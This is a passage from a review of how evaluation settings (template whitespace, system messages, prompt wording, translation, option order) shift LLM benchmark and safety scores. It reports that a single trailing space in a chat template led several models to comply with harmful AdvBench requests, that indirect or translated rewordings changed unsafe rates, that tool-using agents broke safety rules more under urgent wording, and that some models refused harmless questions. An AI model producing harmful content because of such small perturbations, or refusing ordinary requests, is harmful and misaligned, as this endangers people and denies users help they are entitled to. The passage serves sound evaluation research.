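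Further tests on Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gain on MMLU, show when the effect shrinks or disappears. When the options were labelled 1 to 4, the two conventions gave identical scores because this model's tokenizer always splits the space from the digit. With letters, the gain was 2.5 points, more than the spread of about one point from shuffling the options. It fell to 1.9 points when the prompt included five worked examples. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the gain was only 0.5 points and no longer significant, presumably because the reasoning had already determined most answers. This result from one small model suggests that the leading space matters less for models that reason before they answer.

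*Mind the Gap* recommends the joined token for all evaluations, partly because it raises accuracy. That is a weak reason on its own, since an evaluator shouldn't choose a setting because it gives models higher scores. A better reason is that the joined token usually improves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For Gemma 3 4B, the average mismatch on MMLU fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points, and it fell for most of the other models too. Tokenizers also produce the joined token by default, which, along with the better calibration, makes the recommendation reasonable. The recommendation doesn't help readers compare older scores that were reported without the convention used.

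### Larger shifts on TruthfulQA

Among the five other datasets in *Mind the Gap* is TruthfulQA, the only one of the six that evaluators commonly treat as a safety test. The experiment showed the models lettered options, unlike the original multiple-choice version, and counted correct choices. The same eight models came out on top under both conventions:

| Model | Separate space | Joined space | Change |
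|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 73.6% | 75.8% | +2.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67.3% | 68.2% | +0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.3% | 75.0% | +11.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.8% | 63.3% | +2.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60.2% | 64.9% | +4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.6% | 67.4% | +9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 56.1% | 57.8% | +1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.4% | 55.0% | +3.6 |

The 11.7-point gain for Qwen 2.5 72B is the largest in the study. *Mind the Gap* attributes it in the text to HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, but the full results list it under TruthfulQA. The model gained 1.3 points on HellaSwag.

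The typical effect on TruthfulQA was still modest, with a median gain of 1.9 points. All 15 models gained, nine of them significantly. But the gains varied much more across models than on MMLU, so they changed the ranking more. With the separate space, Mistral Small beat Qwen 2.5 72B by 4.0 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. With the joined space, it lost by 6.8 points, or about three standard errors, so an evaluator using that convention would confidently call Qwen the more truthful model.

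Llama 3.1 70B also overtakes Qwen 2.5 7B, a model about a tenth of its size. In all, five of the 105 pairs of models change order. It is unclear why two models moved by around ten points on this test when they gained only 1.3 and 0.5 points on MMLU. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, which is closer to what the public uses, gained 2.2 points.

### A space at the end of the chat template

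Effects can be far larger when the model writes its own answer. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe how, during another experiment, they mistakenly added a space to the end of the chat template for Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, just before its reply. The model then often complied with requests it normally refused.

They then tested 14 open models on 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, using each model's default template with and without the extra space. They counted an output as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so the reported figure is a rate of non-refusal.

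In nine of the 14 models, the rate rose by 37 percentage points or more. Vicuna-7B went from 3 to 100 percent, the original Llama 7B from 1 to 92 percent, and the much larger Qwen2-72B from 0 to 37 percent. The two Llama 2 models stayed at zero, and Llama 3 8B rose from 0 to 3 percent.

The researchers checked the scoring rule by reading 80 outputs, and they agreed with it on 74. The exact confidence interval for its error rate is about 3 to 16 percent. Errors on that scale can't explain a jump from 3 to 100 percent. They might explain smaller changes, such as MPT-7B's rise from 15 to 21 percent, which is also within sampling error for 100 requests.

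Because the space affects models unevenly, it changes their ranking. Vicuna-7B looks safer than MPT-7B without the space (3 percent against 15 percent) but far less safe with it (100 percent against 21 percent). Of the 83 pairs of models whose scores differ in both conditions, 22 (27 percent) change order, although some of those pairs had close scores to begin with. The leading space changes the order of 2 percent of such pairs on MMLU and 5 percent on TruthfulQA.

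The cause again seems to be the training data. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it, so a lone space token is rare. Lin, Brown and colleagues tokenized 10,000 samples of web text and found that, for five of six tokenizers, a number followed the lone space at least 96 percent of the time. None of the chat models normally began a reply with a number. After the extra space, Vicuna-7B did so for 82 percent of the requests and Mistral-7B for 97 percent, often starting a numbered list instead of refusing.

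Llama 2 normally starts its replies with a space, so adding one to the template gives the model a familiar context. The researchers tested this idea by training two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 examples, but with a space before each answer for only one copy. When they added the space to the template, the copy trained with spaces had a harmful-output rate of 23 percent, compared with 99 percent for the other.

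A stray space counts as a mistake rather than an arbitrary choice if the developer has documented the correct template. Many of these models were poorly documented. Lin, Brown and colleagues found template files for only five of the model families they studied, so anyone evaluating the others had to piece the format together from papers or example code. An evaluator who guessed wrong about a space would have obtained a believable score and seen no sign of the problem.

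The same space only slightly reduced Mistral-7B's score on a set of school mathematics problems, while its harmful-output rate rose from 21 to 58 percent. If this holds more widely, an evaluator can't assume from normal capability scores that the template is correct.

### How much one split matters

The two space experiments each change the tokens at one sensitive point, just before the answer. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) measured the effect of splitting a token elsewhere in a text. They took 20 sentences, split one token at a time into two valid smaller ones, and recorded how much the base model OLMo-2-7B changed the probability it gave to a fixed continuation. This produced 526 cases, all with the text unchanged character for character.

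Most splits had little effect. The median split made the continuation about 10 percent less likely, and 39 percent of splits made it more likely. The worst split reduced the continuation's probability by a factor of about 56. Among the splits that lowered the probability, the most damaging tenth accounted for a third of the total effect.

When Wolf and colleagues split more tokens, up to 20 times per sentence, the average effect grew for every sentence but at different rates. About 36 percent of the variation was a rise common to all sentences, 43 percent was specific to the sentence, and only 21 percent depended on which tokens they split. Accidental splits scattered over a benchmark's items might therefore partly average out. A template repeats the same split in every prompt, so its effects can't average out in this way, which may explain why they can be so large.

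These measurements concern the probability of a text, while *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports refusals and harmful responses, which are closer to a safety score. It tests the base model Olmo-3-7B on XSTest with short fixed openings to the model's reply. Two token forms of the word "Okay" led to different rates of refusal and harmful responses, although both moved the model's text towards the style of step-by-step reasoning. A base model has had no safety training, so this is evidence of sensitivity to tokens but doesn't give the size of the effect in a finished assistant.

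### System messages and numerical precision

Evaluators who run an open model also choose the rest of the template and how precisely the computer stores the model's parameters. Beyer and colleagues, whose March 2025 paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested one attack on one model under several reasonable combinations of chat template, system message and numerical precision. They used 100 HarmBench requests for each combination. The attack succeeded on 71 to 85 percent of requests with a system message, depending on the other settings, and on 47 percent without one. In another comparison, mishandled whitespace reduced attack success from 91 to 63 percent.

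With only 100 requests, some of these gaps are hard to tell from chance. The calculations below treat each pair of rates as independent samples:

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit precision (77% to 71%) | 6 points | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Highest and lowest with a system message (85% and 71%) | 14 points | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Lowest with a system message against none (71% and 47%) | 24 points | 6.7 | 3.6 |
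| Correct against mishandled whitespace (91% and 63%) | 28 points | 5.6 | 5.0 |

The 8-bit setting rounds the model's parameters to save memory, and its effect is within sampling noise. Comparing the results request by request could be more sensitive, provided both set-ups used the same requests. If six requests changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, an exact test would give p = 0.03. If seven changed from success to failure and one changed the other way, p would be 0.07. Both cases give the same overall percentages, so the percentages don't show which one happened.

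The 14-point gap may be less significant than it looks, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of several results, and chance alone would widen that difference. The gaps for the missing system message and the whitespace error are too large to be explained by chance.

The direction of the system-message effect is less predictable. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's original system prompt, the model refused fewer safe requests, which suggests it had become less cautious. Beyer and colleagues found that an attack worked less often without a system message. An attack's success rate depends on the attack as well as the model, so their result doesn't show that the model itself was safer without one. But two papers could report success rates of 47 and 77 percent for the same attack on the same model because only one used a system message, and a reader might credit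 the difference to a better defence.

The whitespace case is a mistake, so it tells us little about how much scores vary among defensible set-ups. But 63 percent is an unremarkable attack success rate, so few readers would suspect an error. The stray space in the Vicuna template made a model look more dangerous, whereas this error made an attack look weaker, so readers can't correct for whitespace errors by assuming that they always shift scores in the same direction.

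### Willingness to refuse and ability to discriminate

A change of system message can affect a refusal score in two ways. It can make the model more or less willing to refuse anything, or it can change how well the model tells safe requests from unsafe ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. A standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(refusal rate on unsafe requests) − z(refusal rate on safe requests)

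where z converts a percentage into the matching point on a normal curve. A model that refuses 90 percent of unsafe and 10 percent of safe requests has a d′ of 2.56. If a new system message raised these rates to 95 and 18 percent, d′ would be the same. A benchmark with only unsafe requests would show the harmful-response rate falling by half, and the cost in needless refusals would go unnoticed.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this approach to 13 models. All 13 had a stronger bias toward refusing under the "Refuse" family of system prompts than under the "Answer" family. Most other comparisons between prompt families were not significant, and the direction of the differences varied across models. Changes in discrimination were more limited and depended on the model.

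The models differed greatly on both measures. With other factors set aside, the model accounted for about 91 percent of the remaining variation in discrimination and 94 percent of that in willingness to refuse. This is fairly good news for comparing models, at least when they all receive the same system prompt and the test includes safe requests. But an evaluator who chooses between the "Refuse" and "Answer" prompts is choosing a policy for the model, so the effect of that choice shouldn't be included in an error bar for arbitrary choices.

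### Current and hosted models

Controlled experiments like these show that a setting can change a score, and they are stronger evidence of this than comparisons of published results from laboratories that differ in many ways at once. They don't measure how often evaluators choose each value in practice. Most change only one setting at a time, although settings can interact, as the leading space and step-by-step reasoning did.

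The choice of models is a more serious limitation. Lin, Brown and colleagues mostly tested open models from 2023 and 2024. *Mind the Gap* includes Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, both from 2025, but no model larger than 72 billion parameters, and the two token-level studies from autumn 2026 use base models with 7 billion parameters. Any single number may not hold for a newer model, because a detail of training can remove an effect almost completely, as the contrast between Vicuna and Llama 2 shows.

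Evaluators of hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, have fewer choices. They send messages as text, and the provider's software adds the control tokens and splits the text into tokens. They also generally can't see the probabilities of every possible next token, which is why *Mind the Gap* leaves out commercial models. They can usually still set the system message.

Some providers have let users write the start of the model's reply, and Lin, Brown and colleagues used this feature to test two commercial models of the time. Starting the reply with a space left Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmful-output rate at 0 percent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's went from 19 to 15 percent, a change within sampling error. Certain other single characters raised both models' rates, so the models were sensitive to how a reply begins even though a space had no clear effect.

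A provider's fixed template prevents evaluators from making whitespace errors, and it should give everyone who tests that model the same format. But the provider can change the template or the numerical precision without announcing it, and outsiders would see only a change in scores. When evaluators compare a hosted model with an open-weight one, they can vary only the open model's settings, so the experiment can estimate only that model's contribution to the uncertainty in the gap between the two scores.

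## Experiments on the wording and layout of the test prompt

Even when a provider controls the chat template, the evaluator writes the visible text of the prompt. The evaluator can change the prompt's wording or layout (the capitals, colons and line breaks around the question) while asking for the same thing. Researchers first measured the effect of such changes on capability tests.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar of layouts that varies the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage", the separator after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and measured the range in accuracy, which they call the spread. The largest spread was the much-quoted 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, and the median was 7.5 points.

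They also checked how often a model that led another by at least 2 points under one layout trailed it by at least 2 points under a different layout. For LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, this happened 14 percent of the time, and in 76 percent of those cases both leads were statistically significant. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so much of the effect of layout depended on the model.

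The models were from 2023, and the tasks tested skill. One task asked models to sort passages by type of stereotype, which does not measure whether they avoid stereotypes. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat such findings as "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect" for safety evaluation.

### Layout effects in newer models

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) used the same kinds of layout change to compare five ways of making models less sensitive to them. Across ten tasks, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. Even for the two larger models, the spread reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

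All eight small models in the study had scores that varied more across layouts when they wrote an answer than when the evaluator took the most probable option. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across layouts was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. The scoring method may therefore cause part of the apparent sensitivity to layout, as *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues more generally.

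Training the small models on examples in many layouts raised their accuracy but significantly reduced the spread for only one of the eight. For the two large models, a majority vote over several layouts reduced the average spread to 2.8 and 1.8 points. Both models date from spring 2025, and newer ones may be even less sensitive to layout. But a spread of 3 or 4 points can reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores if they respond to layout differently.

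### Why equivalent prompts get different probabilities

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause by following pairs of equivalent prompts through a model. A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Each layer of the network transforms these numbers, and the last one converts them into probabilities for the next token. Two wordings of a question start out as slightly different numbers. How much the probability of an answer can change depends on how far apart the two hidden states are and how steeply the probability changes between them. For small differences,

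|change in log-probability| ≤ gradient × distance

Here the gradient is the steepness, and the distance is the gap between the two hidden states at the same layer.

If the network pulled equivalent prompts together, the distance between them would shrink towards zero and their probabilities would have to agree. Liu and Chu saw something like this in an image classifier, where pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together over most of the network. In language models, equivalent prompts moved apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between them grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient fell, but not enough to compensate, so the limit on the change in probability rose.

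Because a loose limit allows a large change without causing one, Liu and Chu also overwrote the hidden state of one prompt with that of its equivalent and let the model continue from there. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference between the two prompts in the log-probability of the correct answer was 2.49 without the intervention. It fell to 1.66 when they overwrote the state a quarter of the way through the network, and to 0.73 when they did so three quarters of the way through. In natural logarithms, 2.49 is a factor of about 12 in probability, and 0.73 is a factor of about 2.

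Some reduction was inevitable, because later layers must produce the same output when given identical numbers. The experiment confirms that the difference travels through the hidden state, but it does not explain why training leaves equivalent prompts so far apart. Liu and Chu suggest that a model learns each wording separately. Their formula is an approximation for small distances, and they tested no model above 4 billion parameters.

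Among small changes to the body of a prompt, typing errors usually moved the hidden state the most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then by replacing up to three words with synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this order to tokenization, because a typing error breaks a familiar word into unusual pieces. An evaluator's accidental error may therefore matter more than a deliberate paraphrase.

Their account doesn't predict whether a new wording will make a refusal more or less likely, and the effect can differ from model to model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) instead compares which combinations of input words strongly influence the output before and after a small change to the template. Across 50 open models, no family was consistently the least sensitive.

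### Five forms of 370 harmful requests

Zhou and colleagues tested how the wording of a request affects measured safety. They took 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, covering physical harm, cybercrime, fraud and violence, and prepared four more versions of each. One was a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. The others were a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question.

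They wrote every version in advance, because a model that has to reword a harmful request may refuse or distort it. Five models then received identical prompts at temperature 0, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response contained usable harmful content. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced such a response. The means in the table were calculated from their figures.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed English and Chinese | Indirect | Mean of the five forms | Unsafe in at least one form |
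|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 15.7 | 25.1 |

Averaged over the models, the rates moved little, and no form was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each new form with the original for each model, in 20 tests. Each test used only the requests whose response changed label, and checked whether the changes went mostly one way. Six differences were significant after correction for multiple testing, and five of them were decreases in unsafe responses. The one increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 responses became unsafe and 2 became safe.

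The other 14 results are weak evidence that wording had no effect. Half of the 20 comparisons had about 26 changed labels or fewer, and with so few, the tests could reliably detect only splits at least as lopsided as about 78 to 22.

Refusals and harmful responses sometimes fell together. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the requests in Chinese, its refusal rate fell from 71.4 to 58.6 percent and its unsafe rate from 14.9 to 7.8 percent. The model would therefore seem less safe in Chinese if judged by refusals, but safer if judged by harmful responses. The study's 256-token limit may have contributed, since it could cut off a long answer before any harmful detail appeared.

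DeepSeek-V3 showed the clearest change in ranking, with the highest unsafe rate on the original wording (18.9 percent) and the second lowest on the indirect wording (6.8 percent). The order of two models reversed from the original in 8 of 40 comparisons (ten pairs of models under four new forms), and four of them were under the indirect wording. GPT-4o had the lowest unsafe rate under every form, although its lead over GPT-4o-mini on the paraphrase was only one request.

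Sampling error limits what can be concluded from the reversals. On the original wording, DeepSeek-V3's rate is 11.3 points above GPT-4o-mini's, or about 4.6 standard errors if the two rates are independent. On the indirect wording, it is 1.6 points below, which is less than one standard error. The gap clearly shrank, by about four standard errors, but the data don't establish that DeepSeek-V3 is safer than GPT-4o-mini on the indirect wording.

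### Whether indirect framing is an arbitrary choice

The estimated chance that a change of form reverses the ranking of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini depends heavily on whether the indirect form counts as the same request. The gap between the two models averages 6.9 points over the five forms, with a standard deviation of 5.4. By the earlier formula for rank reversals, a randomly chosen form would reverse their order about 10 percent of the time. Without the indirect form, the mean gap is 9.1 points, the standard deviation is 3.0, and the chance of a reversal drops to about 0.1 percent. Five forms are far too few for a precise estimate.

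Indirect framing often changes the request. The judge rated the original intent as preserved in 82.4 percent of the indirect versions, compared with 92 to 94 percent of the others. A request for instructions on how to do something can easily become an abstract question about how such things happen.

Other experiments suggest that models respond strongly to this difference. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested requests for usable content that models had refused at least some of the time, rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. Models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten versions on every attempt, when about 29 would have been expected if rewriting made no difference.

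*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested 116 controlled rewrites on eight models. Refusal rates shifted particularly when a request for help with an action was reworded as a question about whether the action was acceptable. The models still identified at least 94 percent of the rewritten requests as misconduct, so the rewrites hadn't hidden the topic. A model can reasonably treat discussing misconduct differently from assisting with it.

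Softer requests don't fully explain DeepSeek-V3's result, however. Its refusal rate rose from 77.3 to 85.7 percent on the indirect questions, when simply making the questions milder should have lowered it. The explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Pro better, because it refused less often and gave fewer harmful answers. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the indirect versions, which may have affected its responses to them.

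The direction of the effect also varies. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that Gemma 4 31B complied far more often with indirect wording than with blunt wording, and that most of the resulting answers were harmful by the standard of the original request. This is another reason to report results for indirect wording separately.

The two forms that contain Chinese aren't purely arbitrary either, because they also test the model in another language, which can change the results considerably. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports that Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to none of the English HarmBench requests but to 13.7 percent of the translated variants, while the rate for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 13.0 to 5.3 percent after translation.

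The paraphrase is therefore the only one of Zhou and colleagues' four new forms that is clearly arbitrary. It changed the models' unsafe rates by between −5.1 and +1.6 points, which was still enough to affect close comparisons. For example, DeepSeek-V3's rate was 4.0 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the original wording but 0.5 points below it on the paraphrase.

### The worst case and the average

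Zhou and colleagues conclude that a single wording gives an optimistic estimate of safety, which is true of worst-case exposure. Depending on the model, 5.4 to 13.0 percent of the requests were safe in the original form but unsafe in at least one other. The share of requests that were unsafe in at least one form was 3.3 to 12.9 points higher than the share that were unsafe in the worst single form, but it could hardly have been lower, since it includes every request that was unsafe in that form.

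The claim does not hold for the average. Across the five models, an average of 12.4 percent of responses to the original wording were unsafe, compared with 10.5 percent for the other four forms. Only the two GPT models had a lower unsafe rate on the original wording than their average over all five forms.

The headline figure of 5 to 13 percent counts only changes from safe to unsafe, so on its own it gives the wrong impression of how rewording affected DeepSeek-V3. The model responded harmfully to about 70 requests in their original form and to about 25 in their indirect form, which means at least 45 went from unsafe to safe under that one change. Only 23 went from safe to unsafe under any of the four changes.

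The choice of summary also affects the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the third-lowest mean rate of the five models but the highest union, because different requests failed under different forms. An evaluator interested in the typical request would therefore rank it in the middle, but one worried about attackers who keep rephrasing would rank it last.

The instability also affects harmless requests. As a control, Zhou and colleagues put the 250 safe questions from XSTest through the same process. Depending on the model, between 6 and 18 percent were answered in their original form but refused in another. For DeepSeek-V3 the figure was 18.0 percent, compared with 6.2 percent of harmful requests where the response became unsafe. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 10.0 percent for safe questions and 13.0 percent for harmful requests.

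Rewording therefore seems to change decisions in both directions instead of steadily weakening safety training. The two sets of requests cover different topics, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. Machine translation can also easily distort XSTest's dangerous-sounding questions, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable.

### Two studies disagree about the noise floor

Zhou and colleagues measured their noise floor on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 by running each original request five times at temperature 0. For DeepSeek-V3, the text differed in 98 percent of the repeats. But for both models, none of the responses to the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe, which puts the noise floor between 0 and 1 percent.

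*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first posted in December 2025, reports a much higher floor. Larsen ran 876 prompts from the same two benchmarks on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, the label changed between seeds for 7.8 percent of prompts on average, ranging from 4.9 percent for Gemma 3 12B to 12.0 percent for Qwen3 8B. At temperature 1, the average was 19.4 percent. If Zhou and colleagues' models had a floor of 7.8 percent, much of their 5 to 13 percent could be noise.

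A model's output can vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes this problem in commercial services. According to a passage Willison quotes from the article, the main cause is that the number of requests the server processes together varies with its load. This slightly alters the results of the arithmetic, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

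Variation in the text doesn't explain the disagreement. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4 percent of Larsen's prompts, and its labels still changed for 5.1 percent. DeepSeek-V3's labels didn't change even though its text almost always did.

The difference in labels is a more likely reason. Larsen's judge chose between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, so a move from refusal to partial compliance counted as a flip. Zhou and colleagues only asked whether the response was unsafe. When Larsen merged the partial responses into one of the other categories, the flip rate over all temperatures fell from 24.9 percent to 17.8 or 11.4 percent, depending on the category. Larsen doesn't give these figures for temperature 0 alone, but a proportional fall would reduce the flip rate there from 7.8 percent to between 3.6 and 5.6 percent.

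Larsen's judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same text differently each time. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to the responses for nine of them. Zhou and colleagues ran their judge at temperature 0.

The choice of requests probably matters too. In Larsen's analysis, 89.3 percent of copyright-related prompts were unstable over the full range of settings, compared with 22 percent of hacking-related prompts. Zhou and colleagues' four categories do not include copyright. They also tested different models, and larger or better-trained models may refuse or comply more consistently. Nobody has run the same models through both procedures, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

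The floor of zero covers only two of Zhou and colleagues' five models, not including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest union. Floors probably differ between models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models with similar scores on a few runs per prompt could have substantially different failure rates when each prompt was run more times.

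Repeating one wording also misses some of the judge's errors, because a new wording produces a substantially new response, which the judge may mislabel. When GPT-4o relabelled 250 of the responses, it disagreed with Claude on 12. The totals imply that each judge flagged 2 to 3 percent of the responses as unsafe when the other did not. If these were errors, and they fell on different requests under each of the four new forms, 8 to 11 percent of requests would be flagged under at least one new form even if wording had no effect.

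That assumption is pessimistic, because borderline responses probably recur on the same requests, and a human annotator agreed closely with Claude. Still, it makes the exact figure of 5 to 13 percent uncertain. The six significant tests are firmer evidence that wording matters, since random labelling errors would rarely shift so many requests in the same direction.

### Paraphrases of other prompts

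Neuwinger and colleagues tested paraphrasing on a larger scale. They replaced the harmful words in each prompt with labelled blanks, had a language model translate the resulting template, and filled the blanks again. They also tested two paraphrases of each template. The paraphrases did not increase attack success on HarmBench requests, but on prompts from WildGuard, another collection of harmful requests, they increased it for all seven models tested, by up to 3.7 points.

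Their explanation is that a HarmBench item is a single direct request, which a paraphrase mostly restates. A WildGuard prompt surrounds its request with a framing designed to defeat refusals, and a paraphrase changes that framing. Consistent with this explanation, paraphrasing had a small effect in Zhou and colleagues' data, which also came from direct requests. The explanation suggests that evaluators should expect wording to affect results more in tests built around elaborate scenarios.

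Evidence on safety-related behaviour other than refusal is more limited. In a five-day project in 2026, participants in a research training programme applied 26 variations, from changes in formatting to changes in tone, to a few prompts that tested honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. The effects on 14 models were mostly inconsistent, and more capable models were not clearly steadier. But hypothetical framing increased sycophancy fairly consistently, especially in weaker models. The project used only two or three base prompts per test, so it could show that wording sometimes matters but not how much it would change scores on a full benchmark.

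### Wording in tests of agents

Rewording a prompt could change what an agent does even if its written answer stays the same. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) studied this with 52 harmful tasks in Korean. Each task appeared in a neutral form and with five opening phrases, which made the request polite, indirect, authoritative or urgent, or offered to take responsibility for the outcome. The agents worked with simulated files and services.

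The three Qwen3 models produced no unsafe responses with any wording when they had no access to tools. With tools, they broke safety rules in some runs, most often when the wording was urgent. Between neutral and urgent wording, the violation rate rose from 0 to 5.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 1.9 to 10.3 percent for the 14-billion one, and from 5.1 to 15.4 percent for the 32-billion one.

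The contrast between the two conditions is less reliable than it looks because Kim scored them differently. Kim searched the written responses for phrases that signal refusal or compliance, but scored the tool runs by what the agent did. Zhou and colleagues found that a similar phrase detector missed most unsafe responses. In one of Kim's examples, an agent opened a restricted file and then declined the request in its final message.

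The urgent form also told the agent to check procedures later, which changes the instructions as well as the tone. In a further experiment, Kim removed that clause and compared the shortened form with a neutral opening of similar length. The urgent form still had the higher violation rate for all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The agent's input also included a label naming the form of the request, so the main experiment cannot separate the effects of the wording and the label.

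Wording had a much larger effect on harmless tasks. The smallest model completed 11.5 percent of them with neutral wording and 94.2 percent when the user offered to take responsibility. The largest model did best of the three with neutral wording, but the smallest had the highest average over all six forms. An agent that rarely acts has few opportunities to break a rule, so the smallest model's perfect safety record under neutral wording may be due more to inactivity than to caution.

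## Experiments on the order, labels and presence of answer options

A multiple-choice test adds a list of answer options to the prompt, and the evaluator chooses their order and labels. Changing the order or labels doesn't change the question or the content of the options. The evaluator can also leave the options out, since many questions about bias or sycophancy work as open questions too. This changes the task more, because the model then has to write an answer instead of choosing one.

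### Position bias and label bias

A model has a selection bias if it favours certain options regardless of their content. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two causes. With position bias, the model favours a place in the list, such as the last. With label bias, it gives a higher probability to a particular label, such as A. Researchers can't separate the two with an ordinary prompt, because A is always the label of the first option.

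Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on three capability benchmarks. In one experiment on MMLU, they put the correct answer in the same position in every question. LLaMA-30B scored 68.2 percent when the answer was always A and 41.2 percent when it was always D, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 65.3 and 60.9 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo led by 14 points in the original order, but LLaMA-30B led by 3 points when every correct answer was A. The experiment measures the strength of the bias but not the error in published scores, because no real benchmark puts every correct answer at A.

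To separate the causes, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option, and then removed them. They measured bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation across the letters was 5.5 points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that label bias was the main cause, although several open models remained clearly biased without letters.

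*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputes part of this evidence. It found that another check, shuffling whole options, changed the bias by such varied amounts that the result couldn't rule out position bias. Replacing the letters with rare symbols didn't remove the bias either.

### Averaging over orders

An evaluator can reduce both biases without knowing which is responsible. In Zheng and colleagues' model, the probability of a label is proportional to a product:

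P(label) ∝ prior for the label × belief in the option's content

The prior covers the effects of both letter and place. If the evaluator asks the question in several orders, each option takes its turn with the favoured label. The evaluator then averages the probabilities given to the same content:

average P(option) = (1/k) × the sum, over k orders, of P(the label attached to that option)

In an invented example with two options, a model would give X 60 percent and Y 40 percent based on content alone, but it also favours label A over B by 70 to 30. When X is labelled A, multiplying the content and label weights gives 0.42 for X and 0.12 for Y, so X gets 78 percent after rescaling. When X is labelled B, the products are 0.18 and 0.28, so X gets only 39 percent and the evaluator records Y. The average for X is 58 percent, close to the content-only 60 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the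 probabilities and rescaling would return exactly 60 percent. Both ways of averaging assume that the content affects the model's answer equally in every order.

The number of runs needed to test every order rises quickly with the number of options, from 24 for four options to 120 for five. Zheng and colleagues therefore use cyclic shifts (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), which put each option in each position once and need only four runs for four options.

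Cyclic shifts don't fully balance the relative order of the options, because an option that starts just before another stays just before it in three of the four shifts. This could matter when two options are almost equally plausible. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) found that bias was strongest when the two most plausible options were first and last, and weakest when they were next to each other. Zheng and colleagues tried other sets of orders that also paired every option with every letter and got results similar to those from cyclic shifts, so the imbalance may be minor on average.

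Their own method, PriDe, takes less compute. It estimates the prior from a small share of the questions, such as 5 percent, and uses that estimate to correct the rest. With four options, this takes an average of 1.15 runs per question. But it requires the label probabilities, which evaluators of hosted models often can't see. Those evaluators can still average scores over several orders, or draw a random order for each question. A random order needs no extra runs, but evaluators can measure the size of the bias only if they record the orders.

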